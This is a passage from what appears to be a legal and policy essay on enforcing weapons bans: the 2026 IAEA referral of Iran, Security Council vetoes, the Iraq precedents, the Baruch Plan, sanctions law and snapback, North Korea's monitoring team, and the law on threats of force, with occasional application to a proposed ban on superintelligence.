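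The 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites, according to the text DW quoted. Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed it, AFP reported in *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board found a breach, and the United States soon joined in. The finding itself did not permit an attack, and the Board had not yet referred the matter to the UN Security Council, the only body that could authorise force.

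The Board then waited another fifteen months. It could have reported Iran in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 but did not, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four Western sponsors of the eventual referral. The statement describes reporting as mandatory and defends each delay as a chance for Iran to change course. If governments can postpone a report for over a year on diplomatic grounds, the duty to report is largely discretionary in practice.

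In November 2025, the Board passed a resolution calling for full safeguards and information about Iran's enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspectors would return to the bombed sites, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Russia, China and Niger voted against the September 2026 referral, but it passed because no state has a veto on the Board. Iran's foreign ministry called the referral unlawful. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the ministry's spokesman argued that Iran had never been in non-compliance and that the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the 2025 finding, which came before them and concerned uranium traces that the Agency had been investigating for years, as Murphy (2026) notes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting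 Iran to UN Security Council*.

Iran has a better argument about access to the bombed sites. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the Agency that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Telling inspectors where the uranium is now might also reveal its location to the attackers, so Iran would have a motive for silence whether or not it wanted a bomb.

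The Western governments answer that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances, and that there is now no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. They are probably right about the law, but the United States was an awkward sponsor because it had bombed the sites it was asking the Board to have inspected.

### What the Security Council has done with the referral

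The referral imposed no penalty by itself. Russia and China could veto any further measure, and they had already joined Iran in declaring that the referral "lacks a legal basis", as the Arms Control Association reports in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2006, after both had voted to refer Iran, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The procedure was the same both times, but Russia and China no longer shared the Western powers' aims.

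The first test came eight days after the referral, on 17 September 2026, when the Security Council voted on a US proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Those sanctions had returned in September 2025 through snapback, a process that no veto can stop. Eleven members voted for the proposal and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it.

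The Council had divided the same way on 12 March 2026 over whether to discuss Iran at all, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). That time the eleven won because the veto, which lets Russia and China block substantive decisions on Iran, does not apply to procedural questions such as whether to hold a meeting.

Russia maintains that the UN sanctions expired for good in October 2025, so there was nothing for experts to monitor. In AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the American representative said the two countries vetoed the proposal because the panel would have exposed their own prohibited dealings with Iran. Both explanations may be true. The panel had never started work in any case, because members had not approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed.

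Under a 2022 procedure, the General Assembly debates every veto within ten working days. At the 1 October debate, China's representative blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations". Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains that the Assembly can demand a public justification but cannot override the veto.

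The Council took up the referral on 27 October, when the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to give inspectors immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that three weeks later Grossi told the Board his inspectors had visited only one site in the past quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The Council heard another briefing on 7 December, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports a debate but no decision.

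### How the Council authorised force against Iraq

The Council has never authorised an attack on a state solely for breaking a weapons ban. It came closest with Iraq, where it first authorised force for another reason.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 29 November the Council passed Resolution 678, which gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw. After that date, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for military force, to make Iraq comply and "to restore international peace and security in the area". Twelve members voted for it, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. An American-led coalition then drove Iraq out.

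In April 1991, Resolution 687 set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and accept the removal of any material it could use for nuclear weapons. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new body that answered to the Council, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, which went far beyond what any weapons treaty allowed.

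UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. It also questioned Iraq about large, unexplained imports of material for growing bacteria, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme. Inspectors did this despite constant obstruction, helped by sanctions and occasional threats of bombing. But in 1999 the press reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq's leadership, which damaged UNSCOM's claim to be impartial.

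In December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The United States and the United Kingdom then bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox, starting while the Council was still discussing Butler's report. The two governments relied on Resolution 678, by then eight years old, and on a recent resolution condemning Iraq's refusal to cooperate. Russia and China protested that the Council had not authorised the bombing.

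In November 2002 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441. It declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it "a final opportunity to comply" and sent in a new team of inspectors under Hans Blix. The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain then sought another resolution that would have cleared the way for war. They dropped it in March 2003, when France was threatening a veto and they had not secured the nine votes needed to pass it. The invasion began three days later.

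### The claim that Iraq's breach revived the old authority

The British and American governments argued that they needed no new vote, because Iraq's breach had revived the permission given in 1990. Critics have answered each of the argument's five premises.

1. *Resolution 678 covered disarmament as well as Kuwait.* It permitted force to uphold Resolution 660, the Council's first demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, and "all subsequent relevant resolutions". On the British and American reading, these included the ceasefire resolution of 1991. Critics reply that the phrase meant the ten resolutions on Kuwait that the Council had passed between Resolutions 660 and 678.
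2. *The ceasefire suspended the permission without ending it.* Resolution 687 never withdrew Resolution 678, and it made the ceasefire conditional. But the condition was that Iraq accept the terms, which it did in April 1991. The resolution left it to the Council to take any further steps needed to carry it out.
3. *A serious breach by Iraq ended the suspension.* Supporters cite January 1993, when American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq after the Council had warned it of serious consequences, and the UN Secretary-General said that the raid was within Resolution 678. Critics answer that the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire, so only the Council could declare it over.
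4. *Iraq was in breach and had wasted its last chance.* Resolution 1441 settled the question of past breaches. It was less clear that Iraq had missed its final opportunity, because Blix reported in March 2003 that cooperation had improved and that he needed some months more.
5. *No further decision was necessary.* Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet and "consider" any new breach, and its sponsors had resisted wording that would have required it to "decide". Yet the text also sent new breaches to the Council "for assessment", which would have had little point if any member could already attack. The American ambassador himself told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers", although he added that it did not stop a state from acting to enforce UN resolutions.

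Most international lawyers reject this argument, as did a Dutch government inquiry in 2010. Even if its first two premises are right, nothing in the resolutions gave individual governments the power to decide that the ceasefire was over. The argument does have some basis, because the Council worded its resolutions loosely and did not object to a similar claim in 1993.

On 7 March 2003 Peter Goldsmith, the British attorney general, advised in confidence that there was a "reasonable case" for reviving the Security Council's earlier authorisation of force, but that a further resolution would be the safest course. Ten days later he told Parliament, without that caution, that the war was lawful. Between the two statements, Prime Minister Tony Blair had confirmed to him that Iraq was in further breach. The British government therefore relied on its own leader's word for the breach that was supposed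 to revive the UN authorisation. After the invasion, an American-led search found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles in the early 1990s.

If permissions could revive in this way, they would be very hard to end, because the Council would need a new resolution to cancel one and any permanent member could veto that resolution. The American lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto". The Council could avoid this problem by setting an expiry date or requiring a new vote before any further use of force.

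Council members seem to have learned from the episode. When they imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, they cited Article 41 of the UN Charter, which excludes armed force, and wrote that any additional measures would need further decisions. The return of those sanctions in 2025 therefore did not revive any authorisation to bomb Iran.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed a ban on national atomic weapons under which no state could veto the punishment of violators. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his delegate, presented the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with the uranium mines, and violators would face swift and certain punishment.

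Much of the plan came from a report produced that March by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The group wrote little about punishment. They reasoned that if a state seized the atomic plants on its territory, everyone would know at once and have time to respond. Acheson thought the veto clause was both provocative and pointless, since punishing a great power would mean a major war whatever the voting rules were.

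The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while other countries opened their mines and laboratories to foreigners. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first, then introducing controls later, with the veto unchanged. For the Americans, that meant giving up their atomic advantage in exchange for a promise they could not check.

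The veto was also a real obstacle, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN of 1946. Giving up the veto would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment by a body it could not control. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

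A softer line on punishment would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin's bomb project was well under way by 1946, and he was unlikely to accept foreign managers in Soviet uranium mines. Still, any similar proposal would face one of the same difficulties. A permanent member cannot lose its veto unless it agrees to, and a member that expects to break the ban has the most reason to refuse.

### The veto as a defect and as a safeguard

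The veto protects the five permanent members, and often their allies, from punishment. It can also stop the Council from finding out what is happening. Russia used its veto to end the investigation into Syria's chemical attacks in 2017 and the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in 2024, two years before the vote on Iran's panel. The American veto has similar effects. The Council could not condemn the American strikes on Iran, just as it could not tighten sanctions over Iran's uranium.

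Supporters of the veto can argue that it keeps the Council from starting a war it could not win. Without the veto, nine members could lawfully order an attack on China or the United States, and the countries carrying it out would be fighting a nuclear power. The Charter's drafters also doubted that the great powers would join, or stay in, an organisation that could vote for war against them.

In 2003 the Security Council withheld permission for the invasion of Iraq, which rested on false claims about weapons. The veto was not the only obstacle, because the sponsors had not found the nine votes needed to pass a resolution. The episode therefore supports requiring a collective decision more than it supports giving five countries a veto. The United States and the United Kingdom invaded anyway, but the Council's refusal made it much harder for them to present the war as enforcement of UN decisions.

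The case against the veto is strongest when the Security Council is trying to establish facts. Wrongly authorising an inspection causes some embarrassment and perhaps reveals a few secrets, while wrongly authorising a bombing campaign kills people needlessly. It makes sense for one permanent member's objection to count for more against bombing than against inspection, but the Council's rules let it block either.

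States can decide by treaty who finds a violation, without amending the UN Charter. Amending it would require the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Despite Russian and Chinese opposition, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's rights. A new ban could let a body that votes by majority carry out inspections and find breaches, but could not let it authorise force.

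## Sanctions, their legal forms and their record

A treaty body that cannot authorise force can still organise economic pressure, and governments can apply much of it without anyone's permission. Lawyers distinguish five instruments, which differ mainly in who decides to use them and whether they can be used against a state that never joined the ban.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Who decides | Must the target have broken a rule? | Usable against a non-party? |
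|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council sanctions | Article 41 of the UN Charter | The Council, subject to the veto | No, a threat to the peace is enough | Yes |
| Trade limits in the treaty | The treaty itself, as in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol | The parties, when they draft it | No | Yes |
| Suspension of the treaty | Article 60 of the Vienna Convention | The other parties, jointly or sometimes singly | Yes, and the breach must be material | No |
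| Countermeasures | Customary law | Each injured state | Yes | Only if it has broken some other obligation |
| A state's own sanctions and export controls | Its freedom to choose its trading partners | Each state | No | Yes |

Only the Security Council's sanctions bind every UN member, and a government must apply them even to a country with which it has a free trade agreement. The Council usually sets up a committee of its fifteen members to run each set of sanctions and keep the list of people and companies they cover. These committees decide by consensus, so any member can block a new name. A small panel of experts usually investigates evasion and reports to the Council.

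### Trade limits and suspension

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the best-known trade clause aimed at countries outside a treaty. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The clause exempts a non-party that proves it is keeping to the limits anyway, which makes it easier to defend as protection of the ozone layer rather than a penalty for not signing.

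Such a clause may conflict with world trade rules, which forbid members to discriminate among one another. Legal advisers told the negotiators that the exceptions for health and natural resources would cover it, and no government has challenged it in a trade dispute. Every UN member has since joined the Protocol. It is hard to tell how much the trade clause contributed to this, because richer countries also paid poorer ones to switch and chemical companies had developed substitutes. The clause was a serious threat because the main producers were inside the treaty. A ban on superintelligence could copy the design if its parties included the countries that make advanced chips.

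Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows parties to suspend a treaty after another party commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party other than the violator can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of all the others, as a secret arsenal might under a disarmament treaty.

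This remedy suits a trade agreement better than a weapons ban, because suspending a ban frees the other parties to build the weapon. In February 2019 the United States suspended a 1987 treaty with Moscow that banned intermediate-range land-based missiles, accusing Russia of deploying one, which Russia denied. The treaty ended that August, and within weeks the United States tested a missile with a range the treaty had forbidden. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think the technology would be fatal whoever built it, so they would gain nothing from a right to build it after another party broke the ban.

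### Countermeasures and who may take them

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also set out the conditions for a countermeasure. The target must have breached an obligation, and a government that acts on a mistaken belief that it did commits a breach of its own. Before acting, the government must call on the target to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. It can skip the notice if it must act urgently to protect its rights, for instance by freezing an account before the owner empties it.

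The countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had failed this test when it responded to Hungary's abandonment of a joint dam project by diverting most of the Danube. A countermeasure must aim to make the target comply, so the government must end it once the target does, and should as far as possible choose steps that it can reverse. Freezing a central bank's reserves is easier to reverse than confiscating them. Countermeasures must avoid force and respect fundamental human rights.

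Lawyers disagree about whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures on behalf of others. In 2001 the International Law Commission found few examples of states doing so and left the question open, saying only that such states could take "lawful measures". Opponents cite the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, which held that Nicaragua's conduct towards its neighbours could not justify countermeasures by the United States. They also fear that powerful states would decide for themselves when others had broken the law. Supporters reply that nobody could otherwise enforce obligations owed to the whole world, such as the ban on aggression, and that states now take such countermeasures more often. In 2022 the European Union, the United States and their allies immobilised roughly 300 billion dollars of Russian central bank reserves over the invasion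 of Ukraine, although Russia had not attacked them.

The parties to a weapons ban may not need to settle this dispute. The Commission treats a state as injured if the breach radically changes the position of every state to which the obligation is owed, and its commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. On that reasoning, any party to a ban on nuclear weapons or superintelligence could take countermeasures against a party that cheated.

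### Sanctions that states impose on their own

Most sanctions that a state imposes on its own are retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), because customary law does not oblige states to trade. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American embargo as unlawful intervention, but found that it broke a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. Such treaties are the main legal limit on a state's own sanctions, though many have a security exception whose scope governments dispute.

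Export controls belong to the same category. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and extended the controls to some chips made abroad with American technology. China complained to the World Trade Organization. The United States answered that the controls protected its national security, and that national security was not a question for trade judges.

Secondary sanctions go further by penalising foreign companies that deal with the target. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, large European companies pulled out of Iran, although their own governments wanted the trade to continue and EU law forbade them to obey the American measures. The United States argues that companies remain free to choose between the American and Iranian markets. Critics answer that it is imposing its law on business between foreigners outside its territory.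 A good cause would not give secondary sanctions a lawful basis in jurisdiction if they otherwise lacked one.

Speed is the best argument for unilateral sanctions, since no veto can stop a government from acting alone. In October 2026 the European Union sanctioned North Koreans and Russian entities accused of helping North Korea's weapons programmes (Reddy, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, 2026). Governments can also lift their sanctions quickly when they have something to gain. Under a June 2026 ceasefire agreement, the United States was to waive its sanctions on Iranian oil, but it revoked the waiver on 7 July after attacks on three ships, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026).

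Most UN members have objected to unilateral sanctions for decades. The General Assembly has regularly called on the United States to end its embargo on Cuba since 1992. The vote was 187 to 2 in 2024 and 165 to 7 in 2025. In 2014 the Human Rights Council appointed an independent expert to report on the harm that "unilateral coercive measures" do to human rights. The legal objection is that economic pressure becomes unlawful intervention when it coerces a state over matters it may decide freely. This objection is weak when the target has joined a weapons ban, because it has given up its freedom to decide the matter, and stronger when the target never joined.

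The humanitarian objection to sanctions applies whether or not the target has joined the treaty. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot (2025) compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They linked unilateral sanctions to about 564,000 deaths a year but found no statistical evidence of such an effect for UN sanctions. The number is uncertain despite statistical adjustments, because countries under sanctions are often already in crisis. Western governments say their sanctions exempt food and medicine, but Human Rights Watch found that Iranian patients went short of medicines because banks and suppliers avoided even permitted business.

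### How snapback works

In 2015 the Security Council tried to solve a problem that arises whenever it lifts sanctions in return for promises. If the target cheats, a friendly permanent member can veto the sanctions' return. The Council had just endorsed a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) gives the text of the mechanism, which has four steps:

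1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to "significant non-performance".
2. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft resolution that would keep the old sanctions off.
3. If no member has submitted such a draft after ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
4. If the Council does not adopt the draft, six old sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise. They stay off if the complaining state reports in time that Iran has resolved the issue.

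The Security Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a permanent member can use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent their return.

The United States was the first to try the mechanism, in August 2020. It had left the deal two years earlier but pointed out that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most of the Council dismissed the attempt, and the sanctions did not return.

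France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), which had never left the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They said that Iran's enriched uranium stockpile was more than forty times the agreed limit and that inspectors could not account for its most highly enriched part. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes how South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the required draft. It failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay everything for six months failed by the same vote. The old resolutions came back into effect on the night of 27 September, restoring a ban on uranium enrichment and restrictions on arms, finance and shipping.

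### The dispute over whether snapback was valid

China, Iran and Russia had already called the E3's notification "null and void" in a joint letter of 2 September 2025, according to a second Security Council Report article, *Iran* (2025). Their main argument was that the E3 had lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves, keeping some of their own sanctions and siding with the United States after it left. Their other main argument was that the E3 had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which allows up to 35 days for negotiation before anyone goes to the Council.

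The objection about procedure has some support in the text of the deal. The E3 had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 but suspended it. Yet Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the participants to settle disputes that way. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the British reply that the resolution requires only a participant's notification of what it believes to be significant non-performance, which is probably the right reading of the wording.

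The charge that the E3 broke the deal first is easier to sympathise with, because Iran lost much of the trade it had expected while it was still complying. But the resolution does not require a state to have kept the deal itself before it can complain. If it did, Iran's supporters could have blocked the mechanism by accusing whoever used it, and the protection against vetoes would have had little effect.

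Russia claims that the sanctions have expired for good because Resolution 2231 set an end date of 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was formally adopted. But the fourth step of snapback also cancels the expiry clause, so Russia's argument works only if the notification was invalid, and no court has ruled on whether it was.

Resolution 2231 also states that the provisions of the Iran deal set no precedent for other states. The Council could still use the same device again, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed it. Two of them, Russia and China, have already tried and failed to stop it from being used against Iran.

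### How far the UN sanctions on Iran apply in 2026

Governments disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force because they disagree about snapback. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in March 2026 that the resolution that set up Iran's sanctions committee "long ago lost its force and relevance", according to a United Nations transcript. In October the British ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions bind every member state, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

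The sanctions committee is still not working, despite successful procedural votes to discuss Iran. It has no chair because members cannot agree on one. In March the United States, then president of the Council, took over the chair's duties and drafted a report on the committee's activities, but Russia and China objected to the draft. According to Security Council Report, they apparently also opposed an American request in April to update entries on the sanctions list. Russian and Chinese vetoes in September ended the expert panel's mandate.

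The snapback mechanism therefore restored the prohibitions but not the means of monitoring compliance. A future version would also need to protect the monitors from the veto, perhaps by naming an existing body to take over monitoring automatically.

The United States has looked for ways around the committee. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that Washington plans to concentrate on getting a chair appointed and the list updated. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that Washington also wants a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. One option, according to AP, is a team made up of the E3 and the United States, following the model governments adopted for North Korea.

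Iran's continued refusal to admit inspectors to its bombed sites is weak evidence of how well the sanctions work, because Israel and the United States attacked the country before and after snapback.

### North Korea

After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which banned trade in major weapons, missile and nuclear goods, and luxuries. By the end of 2017, the Council had also banned most of the country's exports, including coal, and limited its oil imports. It had required every government to send home, by December 2019, North Koreans earning money abroad.

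The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea are among the harshest it has ever imposed, but North Korea tested five more nuclear devices as the Council tightened them. The sanctions may still have made its programme more expensive. But enforcement depended heavily on China, which has long accounted for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade, and later on Russia, which began buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

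A panel of experts had reported on evasion of the UN sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, and its work ended the following month. Russia could not end the sanctions, because they have no expiry date and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them. The committee that administers them also remains in place. It amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

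In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the panel. It needs no mandate from the Council, so nobody can veto it, but it also has no UN authority. Its members are the United States and ten of its allies, and North Korea dismisses it as a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

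MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on members' own information and open sources. Before publishing it, the team warned 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, mostly in China and Russia, and earned their government 450 to 800 million dollars in 2025. Russia reportedly disguises some of them as students. The upper estimate for workers is nearly three times the lower one, so the team could easily miss a large rise or fall in their number. Even at the lower figure, though, governments are widely ignoring the 2019 deadline.

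Banned coal exports have also recovered, according to a Seoul human rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The loss of the panel may have contributed, since its reports embarrassed governments and gave banks and insurers names to check. But Russia's new need for North Korean arms and labour would have weakened enforcement anyway, and probably explains the veto too.

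The MSMT's members can act on its findings only through their own laws. In October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activity and its workers abroad. According to The Korea Times article *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026), North Korea replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear state.

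### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, is the source of the most cited success rate for sanctions. It covers 204 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000 and scores each from 1 to 4 on two measures, how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed to that result. An episode counts as a success if the two scores multiplied together reach 9 or more. By this measure, sanctions succeeded 34 per cent of the time. The rate was about half for modest policy changes and closer to 30 per cent for most larger aims.

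Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had listed among 115 cases. Pape accepted five of them. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that in eight the target had never given in, that six were not really cases of economic sanctions, and that three were impossible to judge. His recount brings the success rate below 5 per cent.

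The two sides were partly measuring different things. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, so he didn't credit them with results that force had produced. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that governments rarely use sanctions alone and that a contribution to success still counts. Pape's question is more relevant to a treaty ban whose supporters hope to avoid airstrikes. Both counts also depend on researchers' judgement of why a government changed course, and governments seldom admit to yielding under pressure.

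In *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (2020), Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues gathered 729 cases from 1950 to 2016 and found that the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. They judged success largely by what governments said, which may make the governments that imposed the sanctions look more successful than they were.

In *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho examined about sixty episodes of UN sanctions since 1991. They rated the sanctions effective at changing the target's behaviour about a tenth of the time, and at constraining the target, by making its plans harder to carry out, a little over a quarter of the time. Constraint has some value for a weapons ban because a programme short of money and parts takes longer, but it is worth less if a single success would be fatal.

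### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

All these counts are subject to a selection effect, meaning that the cases they include differ systematically from those they leave out. Suppose ten governments consider building nuclear weapons. Eight depend on American trade and protection, and drop the idea because they expect to lose both. The other two have little to lose and go ahead despite the sanctions that follow. A researcher who counts only sanctions in force would find two failures and no successes, although the threat had stopped the other eight governments.

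Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring sensitive nuclear technology outside international controls. From then on, he found, states that depended more on the United States became less likely to start a programme, though sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way. He used statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

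South Korea and Taiwan had already begun work on nuclear weapons when American pressure made them stop. This suggests that a threat can end a programme in its early stages, as well as prevent one from starting, if the country depends on the state making the threat.

The decline in new programmes also has rival explanations. In a roundtable that the scholarly forum ISSF published on Miller's later book, one critic objected that he neglected the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to stop the spread of the bomb. Two others said he paid too little attention to supply. In the mid-1970s, at about the time the sanctions laws appeared, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Dependence on the United States is also hard to interpret, since many dependent states were allies under American nuclear protection and had less need for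 a bomb. The statistics cannot fully separate these causes, but the South Korean and Taiwanese cases suggest that the threat of sanctions played some part.

A threat of sanctions also needs a believable promise that compliance will bring relief. A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the United States had undermined this promise by punishing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they limited their nuclear programmes. Iran, the clearest example, was keeping within the limits of the 2015 deal when the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. It began to exceed those limits the following year and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above the agreed maximum of 3.67 per cent.

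Miller's mechanism would protect a ban on superintelligence mainly against countries that need something from its members. Most governments could not train a leading AI model without imported chips, so the threat of losing that supply might deter them. The United States and China have much less to fear from this, and American export controls have given China a strong reason to make its own chips.

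## Threats of force and treaties signed under them

Threatening sanctions can stop a weapons programme without anyone having to impose them, and threatening to bomb might do the same. International law generally allows a government to threaten to stop trading with another country, but Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats of force.

### The test for an unlawful threat

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) states that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful "for whatever reason". The Court noted that no state had argued otherwise, not even those that relied on nuclear deterrence.

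A government may warn that it will fight back if invaded, because self-defence would be lawful. It may not threaten to bomb a neighbour's laboratory to force its closure unless the Security Council has authorised the bombing or the bombing would be valid self-defence.

Many states have a standing deterrence policy, announcing that they would use certain weapons against any attacker. The Court neither approved nor condemned such policies in general, and said that whether one counts as a threat depends on various factors. A specific threat, which names a country, a demand and often a date, is easier to judge because it is clear what force is being threatened.

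A treaty that threatened strikes on violators would resemble a policy of deterrence, since the threat would be general and published years ahead, but the strikes would respond to the building of a data centre rather than to an attack. Against a non-party, the threat would therefore usually be as unlawful as the strike. Against a party, its lawfulness would depend on whether the party's advance consent was valid. Drafters could limit the threat to strikes that the UN Charter permits, but the clause would then let states do nothing to a non-party that they could not do already.

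Klingler (2013), in *What the Standoff Over Chemical Weapons in Syria Says About Article 2(4)*, considers whether the ban on threats of force has lapsed through disuse. He thinks it more likely that the ban still stands but that governments face few political consequences for breaking it. He discusses the American secretary of state John Kerry, who said openly during the Syrian crisis that the "threat of force remains".

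### When a threat makes a treaty void

Before the First World War, a treaty that a state signed under threat of force was binding. Lawyers reasoned that a losing state could not otherwise obtain peace. The rule changed after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, when the League of Nations told its members not to recognise treaties obtained by unlawful force. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention now makes a treaty void if an unlawful threat or use of force "procured" it.

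"Force" here means armed force. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, recounts that Soviet-bloc and developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too, and that the industrialised democracies largely opposed this. The negotiators settled for a separate, non-binding declaration condemning such pressure. A country that joins a ban because others threatened to cut off its supply of chips is therefore bound by its signature.

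Article 52 also does not apply to lawful force, meaning force used in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation. Iraq could not have used Article 52 to escape the disarmament terms it accepted in 1991, because the Council had authorised the war that led to them.

The threat must also have caused the state to sign. Rasmussen argues that the link must be reasonably direct, so it is not enough to show that the treaty would never have existed without the threat. If an invader withdrew and the two countries negotiated freely years later, their treaty could stand. The International Court of Justice also expects evidence. In 1973 it accepted that coerced treaties are void, but gave no weight to Iceland's vague suggestion that the British navy had pressured it into a fisheries agreement.

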